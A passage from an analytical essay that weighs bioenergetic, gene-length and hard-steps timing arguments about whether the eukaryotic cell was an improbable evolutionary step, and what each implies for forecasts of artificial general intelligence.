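Lane doesn't think this shortfall alone would stop a bacterium, because a cell can fold extra membrane into its interior, as cyanobacteria do. He thinks the greater burden is the number of genomes a larger cell needs. One genome can support a limited amount of protein production, so he assumes that an enlarged bacterium needs another complete genome for every bacterium-sized portion of active cell. The cell in the example would need 1,000 genomes but have only 100 times the ATP, so each gene copy would have a tenth of the energy it has in an ordinary bacterium. If only a thin layer under the membrane is active, 100 genomes are enough and the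 energy per gene stays the same, but most of the cell is inert.

Giant bacteria fit this description. *Epulopiscium*, which lives in the guts of surgeonfish and grows up to 0.6 mm long, has as many as 200,000 copies of its genome, all close to its membrane. *Thiomargarita* has roughly 8,000 to 17,000 copies in a thin layer around a huge storage compartment.

Large eukaryotes also need many genomes near their respiratory membranes, but theirs are tiny. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes or passed them to the nucleus. Lane calculates that 200,000 mitochondrial genomes of 30,000 DNA letters each total 6 billion letters, whereas the copies in *Epulopiscium* total 760 billion. He thinks the few remaining genes stay in place because mitochondria must adjust their respiratory machinery quickly and locally. The DNA in the nucleus can then grow and change. He calls the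 effect "permissive, not prescriptive", meaning that mitochondria allowed genomes to expand but did not force them to.

Lane and Martin wrote that this rearrangement permitted a 200,000-fold expansion in the number of genes expressed. That figure is a theoretical capacity. In Lane's averages, a single-celled eukaryote has about four times as many genes as a bacterium, 20,000 compared with 5,000. An average bacterium runs on 0.49 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and an average single-celled eukaryote on 2,286. To compare the energy available per gene, Lane imagines a bacterium with 20,000 genes that is enlarged to the eukaryote's size, making it 25 times wider. Its power rises 625-fold, to about 306 picowatts, but it now needs about 15,000 copies of its genome, so each gene copy has about 115,000 times less energy than a gene in the eukaryote. At the size of a large amoeba, the gap is 230,000-fold.

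Very little of that gap comes from the shortage of membrane. The eukaryote has only about 7.5 times as much power as the enlarged bacterium. The remaining factor of about 15,000 arises because the calculation divides the bacterium's power among 15,000 copies of every gene and the eukaryote's among single copies. The gap therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that a large prokaryote needs copies of its whole genome throughout its active volume.

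### Where the membrane runs out

Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov concluded in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015) that genomes could have expanded without a mitochondrion. In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017), they tested whether mitochondria had given cells an energy boost. They used the food that cells consume at different growth rates to estimate the energy needed to build a cell as C = 27V^0.97, where C is in billions of ATP molecules and V is the cell's volume in cubic micrometres. The same curve fits bacteria and eukaryotes without a break.

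By this formula, a cell ten times wider takes about 810 times as much energy to build. If membrane area limited energy production, bacteria should build new material at a rate proportional to V^(2/3), which would be 100 times higher for the wider cell. The data for bacteria give an exponent of about 1.14, so larger bacteria build material slightly faster for their size, though the range of sizes is limited and the estimate is uncertain.

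Bacteria also seem to have more membrane than they need to make ATP. Lynch and Marinov estimate that ATP synthase covers about 1% of a bacterium's membrane. If the eukaryotes they examined had all their ATP synthase on the outer membrane, it would cover 5% to 7%, and the rest of the respiratory machinery would cover another 30% or so. Mitochondria also take a lot of energy to build. Making the lipids in their membranes directly uses about 5% of a cell's energy budget for growth, or about 15% if one includes the energy the cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials.

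Lynch and Marinov explain large genomes through population genetics instead. Selection can remove a useless gene only if the gene consumes more than roughly 1/N of the cell's budget, where N is the effective population size, a measure of how weak random fluctuations are in the population. A gene takes a smaller share of a large cell's budget, and large organisms usually have smaller populations, so they are more likely to retain useless DNA. Energy per gene plays no part in this explanation. *Multidomain ribosomal protein trees and the planctobacterial origin of neomura (eukaryotes, archaebacteria)* dismisses energy per gene as biologically meaningless because selection acts on differences in reproductive rate. It proposes that the real limit is DNA copying time, which increases in proportion to the length of a bacterial genome. Lane had already objected to explanations of this kind, because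 some bacteria divide their DNA among several separately copied pieces and have still stayed simple.

In *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity*, Chiyomaru and Takemoto (2020) assembled a larger dataset and corrected for cell size and shared ancestry. They found a smaller energy difference between prokaryotes and eukaryotes than Lane and Martin had reported.

Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez (2022), in *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes*, take a position between the two camps. They noticed that in Lynch and Marinov's data the number of ATP synthases rises faster than the cell's surface area, roughly as the area to the power 1.26. A cell ten times wider would need about 330 times as many on 100 times the surface, so they would be more than three times as crowded. At some size the membrane must run out of room, and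 ASU News gives this limit as around 1,000 cubic micrometres. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, so it would have to be ten times wider to reach the limit. Many eukaryotes are smaller than that limit. Keeping complete genome copies throughout the cell also eventually becomes a disadvantage, but prokaryotes and eukaryotes overlap considerably in gene number before it does.

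Surface area probably limits cell size, but only at a size too large to explain why smaller cells lacked a nucleus or a complex cytoskeleton. Schavemaker thinks mitochondria may have helped cells grow large without being essential to the transition to complex cells.

### The argument over ATP accounting

Supporters of the energy argument did not accept these results. In reply to the 2015 calculation, Lane and Martin said that their hypothesis concerned energy supply, whereas Lynch and Marinov had counted only demand. In *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, Martin and colleagues later challenged the published measurements behind the 2017 study. Lynch and Marinov answered in *Response to Martin and colleagues* (2018) that their conclusions were unchanged.

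Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, disputes how Lynch and Marinov calculate the ATP a cell needs. They count about 23.5 ATP for each amino acid a cell makes, but most of that is ATP the cell would have gained by burning the ingredients. Martin argues that a growing cell needs the amino acids, so it cannot burn the same molecules for energy. Biochemists in the 1970s had put the net requirement for *E. coli* growing on glucose at 0.28 ATP per amino acid, because several of the pathways yield ATP. In a sequel, *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, Martin (2026) adds up the ATP use that Lynch's method implies for one *E. coli* division and gets 44 billion ATP, whereas measured growth yields imply a supply of about 10.5 billion.

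Lost opportunities are reasonable to count when comparing two competing strains, since one strain may burn what another builds into protein. But they don't belong in a sum of the ATP a cell physically uses, and Martin is right that a sum including them can't be compared with supply. His objection does less to weaken the finding that the growth curve has no break between prokaryotes and eukaryotes. That curve came from measured food consumption, and if the conversion to ATP exaggerated every cell's use by the same factor, the coefficient of 27 would be too high but the exponent of 0.97 would not change. For lipids, Lynch and Marinov had also reported the ATP used directly as a separate figure. When they checked whether ATP synthase could meet the demand, they assumed that ATP supplied only about 15% of the energy for building a cell.

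Martin's better objection to Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez is that they gave host and symbiont the same metabolism. Two cells that live on the same food compete for it, so such a model is unlikely to show much benefit from their union. In Martin's own version, the host was a methanogen, an archaeon that lives on hydrogen and carbon dioxide and makes all its amino acids. Genes from the symbiont then allowed it to import amino acids. For each gram of cells, the host would save about 24 of the 43 millimoles of ATP it had been using to make protein. Linking the amino acids in a gram of cells takes only about 19 millimoles, so the savings would let the host make large amounts of experimental protein, most of it useless. In Martin's account, the surplus ATP supported this trial and error rather than larger cells.

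This version is more precise than the original but also easier to challenge. Martin concedes that an archaeon already living on amino acids would have gained little. The two cultured Asgard archaea he knows of do live on amino acids, although he cites evidence that their ancestors used hydrogen. He also describes salt-loving archaea that descend from methanogens, acquired many bacterial genes and made the same switch of diet, but never acquired an organelle or became complex. If he is right about their history, the energy saving did not require a mitochondrion, and spare energy was not enough to produce a complex cell. Kay and colleagues' late date for the mitochondrion also poses a problem for his account.

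### Gene length and the search for new proteins

The second kind of barrier concerns information. A gene uses three DNA letters to specify each amino acid in a protein. Nearly all of a typical prokaryotic gene codes for protein, so 1,200 letters give about 400 amino acids. Most eukaryotic genes also contain noncoding stretches, chiefly introns, which the cell cuts out of its RNA copy of the gene before building the protein. The cell can make several proteins from one gene by joining the remaining pieces in different ways.

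*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) compares average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species, most of them bacteria. Up to an average gene length of about 1,500 DNA letters, genes and proteins lengthen together. In species with longer genes, including humans (about 68,000 letters on average), the average protein stays near 500 amino acids and nearly all the extra gene length is noncoding.

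The model of gene growth repeatedly picks a gene at random and multiplies its length by a random factor, ζ, which represents events such as the duplication of part of a gene. After n changes, the length is L₀ζ₁ζ₂…ζₙ. The logarithm of the length is then a sum of many small random terms, so its distribution tends towards a bell curve. Gene lengths fit this pattern in the large majority of species examined. The average length grows exponentially, as L(t) = L₀e^(kt), where k is the average of ζ minus one. The fitted value of L₀, the average gene length in the last universal common ancestor of all life, is 554 letters, and the fitted value of k is about 0.00101 per million years. At that rate, average gene length doubles roughly every 690 million years.

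Muro and colleagues interpret the bend at 1,500 letters as the point where searching for useful longer proteins became infeasible. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so each one added to a protein multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20. On their account, early cells controlled their genes with proteins alone and could improve that control by evolving longer proteins until they reached this limit. Noncoding sequences then provided a different way to regulate genes, and the number of workable combinations grew again.

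They call the change a phase transition, a term that suggests something more sudden than their equations describe. They measure the noncoding share of the average gene, ρ:

ρ = 0 when L is at most 1,500; ρ = 1 − 1,500/L when L is greater.

The noncoding share of the average gene is zero at a length of 1,500 letters, 9% at 1,650, and half at 3,000. The share rises continuously, but the slope of the graph changes abruptly, which physicists call a second-order transition. Heated iron loses its magnetism in this way, whereas the freezing of water is a first-order transition, which involves a jump. The graph plots the share against gene length, not time. The model's growth law implies that the average gene would take about 690 million years to go from entirely coding to half noncoding.

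Muro and colleagues report two further signs of a transition. Among species with similar gene lengths, the noncoding share varies most near 1,500 letters, as expected near a critical point, and this held when they sampled at most ten species for each length. The second sign comes from computer science, where some search problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, are easy when small, become very hard at a certain size, and then get easier as a different type of solution becomes available. They measure evolution's difficulty as time per letter, t/L, and find that it peaks around the same gene length.

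That peak is weak evidence of difficulty, because anything that grows exponentially, such as a savings balance earning compound interest, produces one. Rearranging the growth law gives t/L = ln(L/L₀)/(kL), which is greatest when L is e times L₀, or 2.718 × 554 ≈ 1,506. This value is curiously close to the bend in the protein data, but a single numerical match does not measure how hard proteins were to find.

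### Other explanations for the bend

The bend itself looks real. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* compares genome length with gene number in more than 24,000 database entries and finds a similar bend. A tenfold increase in genome length comes with about nine times as many genes in prokaryotes but only about twice as many in eukaryotes.

Whether a failed search caused the plateau in protein length is much less certain. Muro and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes the upper limit to the resources needed to make long proteins and the time they take to fold. Either could produce a plateau even if long proteins were easy to find. Lynch's population genetics could also explain the noncoding DNA, since small populations fail to remove it. Some of that DNA could later have become useful for regulation.

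The number of possible sequences is also a poor guide to how hard a search is. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* illustrates this with protein folding. A chain of 300 amino acids has more than 10^285 possible shapes, and a blind search through them would never finish. Yet most proteins fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences whose energy falls as they approach the right shape. Evolution can also build a long protein by joining or duplicating working parts, which is the process in Muro and colleagues' growth model. Showing that longer proteins were beyond reach would require knowing how often such changes produce something useful.

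Living prokaryotes also seem to be below the supposed limit. *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life* gives a median protein length of 270 amino acids in bacteria, 242 in archaea and 353 in eukaryotes. A few very long proteins can raise the average above the median, but these figures still put most prokaryotes some way below the 500 amino acids at which growth is supposed to stop. The model offers a reason why lineages changed course when they reached the limit, but doesn't explain why bacteria never reached it.

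The timescale has a related problem. The growth law dates each group to when its ancestors separated from ours, so living bacteria represent life billions of years ago, even though they have had as long to evolve as people have. If the same law applied to every lineage, the average bacterial gene would now be about 21,000 letters long. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct history from a "photo finish" of living species and ignore how species split.

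Muro and colleagues' model puts the critical point about a billion years after the last universal common ancestor, or about 2.6 billion years ago if that ancestor lived 3.6 billion years ago, as they assume. On Kay and colleagues' molecular clock, the host was duplicating genes for its cytoskeleton and internal membranes during this period, but the merger came about 400 million years later and the last common ancestor of eukaryotes at least 800 million years later. The gap matters because Muro and colleagues also write that noncoding sequences could grow only after many mitochondrial genes had moved to the nucleus. On Kay and colleagues' dates, the mitochondrion's lineage had not yet separated from other known bacteria 2.6 billion years ago.

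### What would correspond to energy per gene

These biologists' claims are about cells, so applying the energy argument to AI is an extrapolation, and it requires a counterpart to energy per gene. The nearest candidate is computation per parameter. A standard language model uses every parameter in every prediction, and once trained, it performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs ten times the computation.

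Bacteria and AI models differ in how their supply scales with size. A bacterium's energy supply depends on its surface area, which grows more slowly than its volume, so the supply falls behind as the cell grows. A model gets its computation from outside, and a developer who builds one ten times larger can use ten times as many chips. Money, chips or electricity may run short, but those limits depend on prices and construction, not on the model's shape. Such shortages also harm a developer less than a shortage of ATP harms a cell. A developer with half the chips can often complete the same training run in about twice the time, while a cell that grows at half speed loses out to its competitors.

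The same geometry applies to computer chips. If a chip becomes ten times wider, it has room for 100 times as many circuits but only ten times as much edge for connections, so the circuits may have to wait for data. The simplest way to train a model on many machines is to keep a complete copy on each, much as the giant bacterium keeps many copies of its genome. When the copies no longer fit in memory, engineers divide the parameters among the machines. Mitochondria similarly avoid carrying a full genome, but engineers introduced this division deliberately when memory ran short. The parallel therefore gives no reason to expect a long plateau that only a rare accident could end.

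Martin's later version is easier to apply to AI, because AI developers also need resources for experiments that mostly fail. Spare computation lets them try more ideas. But the surplus can increase by any amount, so the comparison suggests that progress would speed up as it grew, with no threshold.

### Search walls in AI

Muro and colleagues compare evolution with search algorithms, but their results concern genes. Extended to AI, their model would predict that a method improves until the solutions it is searching for become too large to find, and improves again only after a change in how solutions are encoded.

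A large number of possible solutions would not by itself create such a barrier. A model with billions of parameters has a vast number of possible settings, but gradient descent follows the slope of the loss function instead of trying them one by one, and adding parameters often makes a good solution easier to reach.

AI researchers have nevertheless met at least one barrier of roughly this kind. In 2015 a team at Microsoft found that an image classifier with 56 layers of computing units did worse than one with 20 layers, even on the pictures used to train it. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input along unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find a solution that good. The team changed the design so that each block of layers computed an adjustment, F(x), and added it to the block's input, x. A block would then pass its input along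 unchanged if F(x) was zero. With this design, the team successfully trained networks with more than 100 layers.

This is a real case of a search that failed as its object grew and recovered after a change of encoding. Unlike in Muro and colleagues' account, where proteins stopped getting longer, networks kept getting deeper. Having a language model write out intermediate steps is a closer match in that respect, because the model's number of layers stays fixed. This limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces the next fragment of text. It can reuse the same layers by writing steps and reading them back, much as a eukaryotic cell gets several proteins from one gene. But the limit here is on what one pass through the layers can compute, not on what training can find.

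These two cases make it plausible that an AI method could stall and then recover after a redesign. They are not evidence that reaching AGI will require such a redesign, and researchers didn't have to wait for blind variation to produce the new design in either case.

The two biological models also have opposite implications for the claim that complex cells, and by extension general intelligence, are improbable. The energy argument depends on a rare accident. Lane knew of only two cases of prokaryotes living inside other prokaryotes. Martin stresses that one of the roughly 10^40 prokaryotic cells that have ever lived became the ancestor of all mitochondria, and one became its host. In Muro and colleagues' model, average gene length reaches the critical point after about a billion years of ordinary growth, without a rare accident.

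## Timing statistics and whether the eukaryotic step was improbable

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter began a line of argument that undermines the use of the long wait for complex cells as a measure of how unlikely they were. If he was right, a fairly unlikely step and an almost impossible one would have similar dates in the geological record of any planet with observers.

### Carter's coincidence

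According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025), Carter started from the observation that people appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year life. The pace of evolution depends on biology and the lifetime of a star on physics, so there is no obvious reason for the time people took to appear to be within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime.

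Carter compared them with a third, unknown time, which is how long evolution would take on average to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable forever. If that average were much shorter than the Sun's life, people should find themselves on a much younger Earth. If the two were about the same, it would be a coincidence. If the average were much longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before observers evolved. Observers would exist only on the exceptional planets where they evolved in time, and they would usually arrive late. Carter preferred this third possibility.

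He proposed one or two hard steps, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final advance in the brain as candidates. The eukaryotic cell became a candidate later. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidates and found the eukaryotic cell on six. Only the origins of life and of *Homo sapiens* were on all eight.

### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order on a planet that stays habitable for a time T. Once the previous step has happened, step i has a constant chance λᵢ per unit of time, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ and the probability density for a wait t is λᵢe^(−λᵢt). For a hard step, λᵢT is much smaller than 1, so the exponential stays close to 1 for the whole window and the density is approximately λᵢ. A hard step is therefore about equally likely to happen at any time in the window after the previous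 step.

Any particular set of n waits therefore has a density of about λ₁λ₂…λₙ, provided the waits add up to less than T. The total chance of success is this density multiplied by the volume of all the allowed combinations. If the n dates could fall anywhere in the window, that volume would be Tⁿ, but only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. So:

P(all n steps succeed in order) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ/n!

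The rates determine how many planets succeed, but they don't affect the timing of the steps on those that do, because dividing the density by P cancels the rates and leaves n!/Tⁿ for every allowed set of waits. The dates then behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each has an average length of T/(n + 1). The last piece is the habitable time left after the final step.

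With T = 5 billion years and n = 4, each piece averages 1 billion years. The difficulties in this example are invented:

| Step | Average wait with no time limit (billion years) | Average wait where all four succeed (billion years) | Average date of the step (billion years into the window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | about 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 500 | about 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5,000 | about 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 50,000 | about 1 | 4 |

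Here Tⁿ/n! is 625/24, or about 26, and the product of the rates is 1 in 6.25 × 10¹², so about one planet in 240 billion completes the sequence. If the second step were a million times harder, a million times fewer planets would complete the sequence, but on those that did, that step would still take about a billion years.

The economist Robin Hanson noticed in 1998 that the spacing does not depend on the steps being equally hard. He gave the example of a person with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful attempt he describes, the three longest times are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, and nobody could tell from them which lock was which. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous has extended the result to branching trees of possible paths.

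The wait for eukaryotes is therefore good evidence that the step was not very easy, since a step that takes 10 million years on average would hardly ever take a billion. But the wait does not measure how hard the step was, because a billion-year wait is about equally likely whether the true average is a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion. For the same reason, the dispute over when the mitochondrion arrived has little bearing on how probable the step was.

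### How many hard steps there could have been

The time left over gives a rough estimate of the number of steps, n, because it should average T/(n + 1), where T is the length of the habitable period. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun shone steadily, which left about 5 billion years and implied only one or two steps. Later climate models cut the remaining time to roughly 1 billion years, which allows for more steps. Carter raised his number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

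Much larger numbers of hard steps fit the Earth's timing badly. The chance that a successful planet finishes by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite Hanson's calculation that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. They also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since people and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. So our ancestors may have got through a few extremely improbable steps by luck, but the evolution of the brain can't have depended on hundreds of them.

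### How rare the dates make intelligence

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie et al., 2021) instead takes the steps to be the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence, and estimates how long each would take on average.

Before looking at the dates, they assigned equal prior probability to every tenfold range of average waits, from the few minutes in which a fast bacterium divides up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated these probabilities on the dates, correcting for the fact that nobody could observe a planet where a step had failed. Short average waits became very improbable, but long ones did not, because the likelihood levels off at the constant n!/Tⁿ as the waits get longer.

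The update lowered the probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence from 18% to 0.03%. It lowered the probability that the chance is better than one in 10²⁴, which is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe, from 71% to 11%.

These figures depend heavily on the upper end of the prior, because the dates don't rule out very long average waits. In a version with three steps, capping each average wait at about 6 billion years is enough to give a 50% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a cap unreasonable because biologists understand so little about how these steps happened. That objection is fair, but it means that "exceptionally rare" comes largely from spreading probability over many orders of magnitude. A better theory of how the eukaryotic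 cell formed could change the answer a great deal. An earlier fossil would not change it much, because by their calculation even eukaryotes 3 billion years ago would be compatible with an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years.

### Waiting for oxygen

The model also assumes that each step could have happened at any time after the one before it. Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason for people to have arrived much later than evolution alone required. Mills and colleagues reply that geology provides one, because humans could not have breathed the air for most of the Earth's history.

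Oxygen was almost absent from the atmosphere until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Mills and colleagues estimate that eukaryotes needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's level to originate, for respiration and making steroids, which rules out roughly the first half of the Earth's history. People need more than half of today's level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years. Open fires need nearly 88% of today's level. On this view, people evolved late because the conditions for them arose late, and there may have been no hard steps at all. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

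Kay and colleagues' gene dates partly support this account. They place the merger soon after oxygen rose, but the host's cytoskeleton and membrane genes began duplicating well before that, so a shortage of oxygen in the air can't have held those duplications back.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the idea by setting the chance of their last two transitions to zero until oxygen levels and land vertebrates made them possible. Fast rates became more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still lay on rates that give intelligence a chance below one in 10¹². The likelihood was still flat at one end, so the prior still influenced the result.

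Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025. He grants that any one of the known steps might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but he objects that this leaves unexplained two regularities that hard steps predict. The great changes in the history of life are spaced fairly evenly, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the Earth will remain habitable. He adds that the sky appears empty of civilisations, so something on the way from dead matter to a visible civilisation must be extremely improbable. If the improbable part was none of the steps already taken on Earth, it must lie in one-off starting conditions or in the future.

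The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. The five most popular candidates are on average 0.84 billion years apart, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years. Randomly timed hard steps would usually be less regular. In the example with four steps and 5 billion years, the standard deviation of a gap is about 0.8 billion years. One likely reason is that Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson had proposed even spacing as a test for candidates, so events that clustered together tended to be left off the lists.

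Hanson's point about the remaining time is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's list. Oxygen explains why people could not have come earlier, but the chemistry of the atmosphere takes about as long as the Sun keeps Earth habitable, and that match needs an explanation too. It could be another coincidence or the result of a physical link between the Sun and the atmosphere.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) proposes a compromise that keeps the hard steps but adds delays after them, during which the planet is changing and the next step can't happen. With n steps in a window of length T and delays totalling Δ, the average date of the last step is (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). With humans arriving four-fifths of the way through a 5.7-billion-year window, the original model fits best with four steps. Adding 1.5 billion years of delay reduces this to two or three,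 including the origin of humans. Watson's preferred earlier steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell. He is less sure of the second, because eukaryotes appeared fairly soon after oxygen rose and may have been close to inevitable by then.

Telescopes may help decide between these accounts. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson expects astronomers to find almost none. Oxygen can form without life, so he would want to see methane alongside it. Finding both gases would show that photosynthesis was not a hard step, but it would not settle how probable the eukaryotic cell was, since bacteria can oxygenate a planet without eukaryotes.

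### What a single surviving origin proves

All known eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, which is the other main reason to think their origin was improbable. By contrast, eyes evolved perhaps 40 times and are not generally considered a hard step.

We can infer little about the odds from the first origin of eukaryotes, since people would not exist without it. The absence of a second origin is better evidence. If new eukaryotes could have arisen at a constant rate over the last 1.8 billion years, the chance of seeing none is e^(−1.8/w), where w is the average wait in billions of years. That chance is 17% for an average wait of 1 billion years, 84% for 10 billion and 99.8% for 1,000 billion. A single origin is therefore evidence against a short wait, but it hardly helps distinguish a long wait from an astronomically long one.

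Even this modest conclusion requires that a second origin could have succeeded and that biologists would know about it, and Mills and colleagues doubt both. The first lineage to acquire a new ability may occupy the available niches and shut out later arrivals, or change the environment so that the event can't recur. The origin of life may be an example, because photosynthesis added oxygen to the air and destroyed the conditions in which life began.

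Alternatively, other origins may have happened and left no trace. *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired photosynthetic compartments independently of plants, has only three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise it as a separate origin of photosynthetic compartments. Some of the puzzling early fossils that they classify as eukaryotes could also come from other mergers of archaea and bacteria. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are concentrated in the distant past, as one would expect if the evidence of other instances had been lost over time.

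A single surviving origin of eukaryotes is compatible with a rare event, a common event whose later instances failed, or a common event whose other products went extinct. These possibilities are not evidence that eukaryotes did arise more than once. A confirmed second origin would be far more informative, because it would rule out the extremely long waits that the dates leave open.

### The argument that engineers can do what evolution did

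Some philosophers and technologists, including David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, have argued from evolution for optimism about AI. Blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument also assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Our existence can't establish that, because of an observation selection effect. In their extreme example, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ life-bearing planets ever produces human-level intelligence, and the people on that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there.

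That conclusion depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers disagree about. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare two proposed rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers like you. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so once you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers, which makes tails 100 times as probable as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number cancels that advantage,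 and the probability of heads returns to one half.

Applied to evolution, the first rule gives Carter's result. All evolved observers find that evolution succeeded, whether success is common or rare, so they can't infer from it how common success is. The second rule favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of around 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would then be that many times more observers. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that factor. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would overturn their own conclusion.

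The second rule greatly helps the argument for AI, but it has an implausible implication. Anyone who initially gave any probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them would have to become certain that it does. If that implication is wrong, a conclusion about AI that relies on the rule loses its support.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes a separate objection to Carter, made by Whitmire about the origin of life. Carter gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether its origin was easy or hard, because we already know that it happened. Whitmire replies that we should use the probability it had beforehand, which would make life on Earth evidence for an easy origin. He would be right if someone had picked the Earth at random from all habitable planets. But Carter's argument is that the Earth is not a random sample,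 because people study it as the planet they evolved on.

### Octopuses, crows and the ancestors they share with us

Shulman and Bostrom find evidence that holds up under the less generous rule in convergent evolution, where separate lineages arrive at the same ability. Human existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own line, but not that it evolved in octopuses or crows. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Getting from a simple nervous system to this level evidently did not take extraordinary luck.

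The evidence covers only what happened after the lineages separated. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited eukaryotic cells from the same ancestor. All three therefore depend on a single origin of those cells, and we can't estimate how improbable it was by counting intelligent animals. The same problem applies to early neurons and to less visible features such as opsins, which are light-sensitive proteins. Eyes evolved many times, but always with opsins that the common ancestor already had.

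The evidence from convergence also stops short of human ability. No octopus or crow has reached it, and their brains may work in a way that would not extend that far, much as a chess program can't be turned into a general reasoner. The absence of a second human-level species also proves little, since people have driven many potential rivals to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that convergence and timing together count against extreme difficulty after the first nervous systems, and so give the argument for AI moderate support. They leave open how hard the earlier steps were.

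### Improbable for cells and necessary for engineers

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, uses the same contrast to ask where a simulation of evolution should start. He calls an outcome contingent if small changes in circumstances would have prevented it, and convergent if evolution would probably reach it anyway. He follows Lane in treating the merger behind the eukaryotic cell as highly contingent. He treats multicellular life, which has evolved many times, as convergent. He suggests starting at a digital counterpart of multicellularity, with the means of copying, varying and interpreting genes already built in. Starting there would avoid the wait for anything like the eukaryotic merger.

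Hannun also gives two examples in which evolution's record is a poor guide to engineering. Flight evolved four times, yet engineers did better by working out aerodynamic principles than by evolving flying machines. The wheel is easy to design, but evolution is thought to have produced it only once, in the rotating tail of bacteria. He thinks human-like intelligence resembles neither case because it is hard to design and not obviously convergent.

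The eukaryotic step looks more like the wheel, at least if mitochondria mattered because they removed an energy shortage. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electrical power, so AI developers don't have to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. In that case, even a one in 10²⁴ chance of acquiring mitochondria would have no bearing on AGI. The improbability would matter only if the step overcame a problem that every intelligent system must solve, and engineers had no easier way to solve it.

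Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose a kind of difficulty that might be more general. They think the truly hard steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, because in both, a code and the machinery that interprets it depended on each other and had to emerge together. Genes, for instance, encode the machinery that reads them. This is a conjecture, and the eukaryotic cell is not one of its two main cases, since both partners in the merger already had the genetic code. Even if the conjecture is right about language, AI developers did not have to repeat that step from nothing, because they train language models on text that people have already written.

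Evidence that the eukaryotic step was easy would not show that AGI is easy either. If eukaryotes were nearly inevitable once there was enough oxygen, there would be one less reason to think intelligence is rare in the universe, but AGI could still depend on a problem that cells never faced. The hard-steps formula could not give the odds of solving that problem, because it assumes a constant chance of success. Hanson's example is a lock-picker with no memory, who is as likely to succeed in the last minute as in the first. Engineers record what failed, so their chance of success can change with every attempt.

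## Estimates of how much computation evolution used

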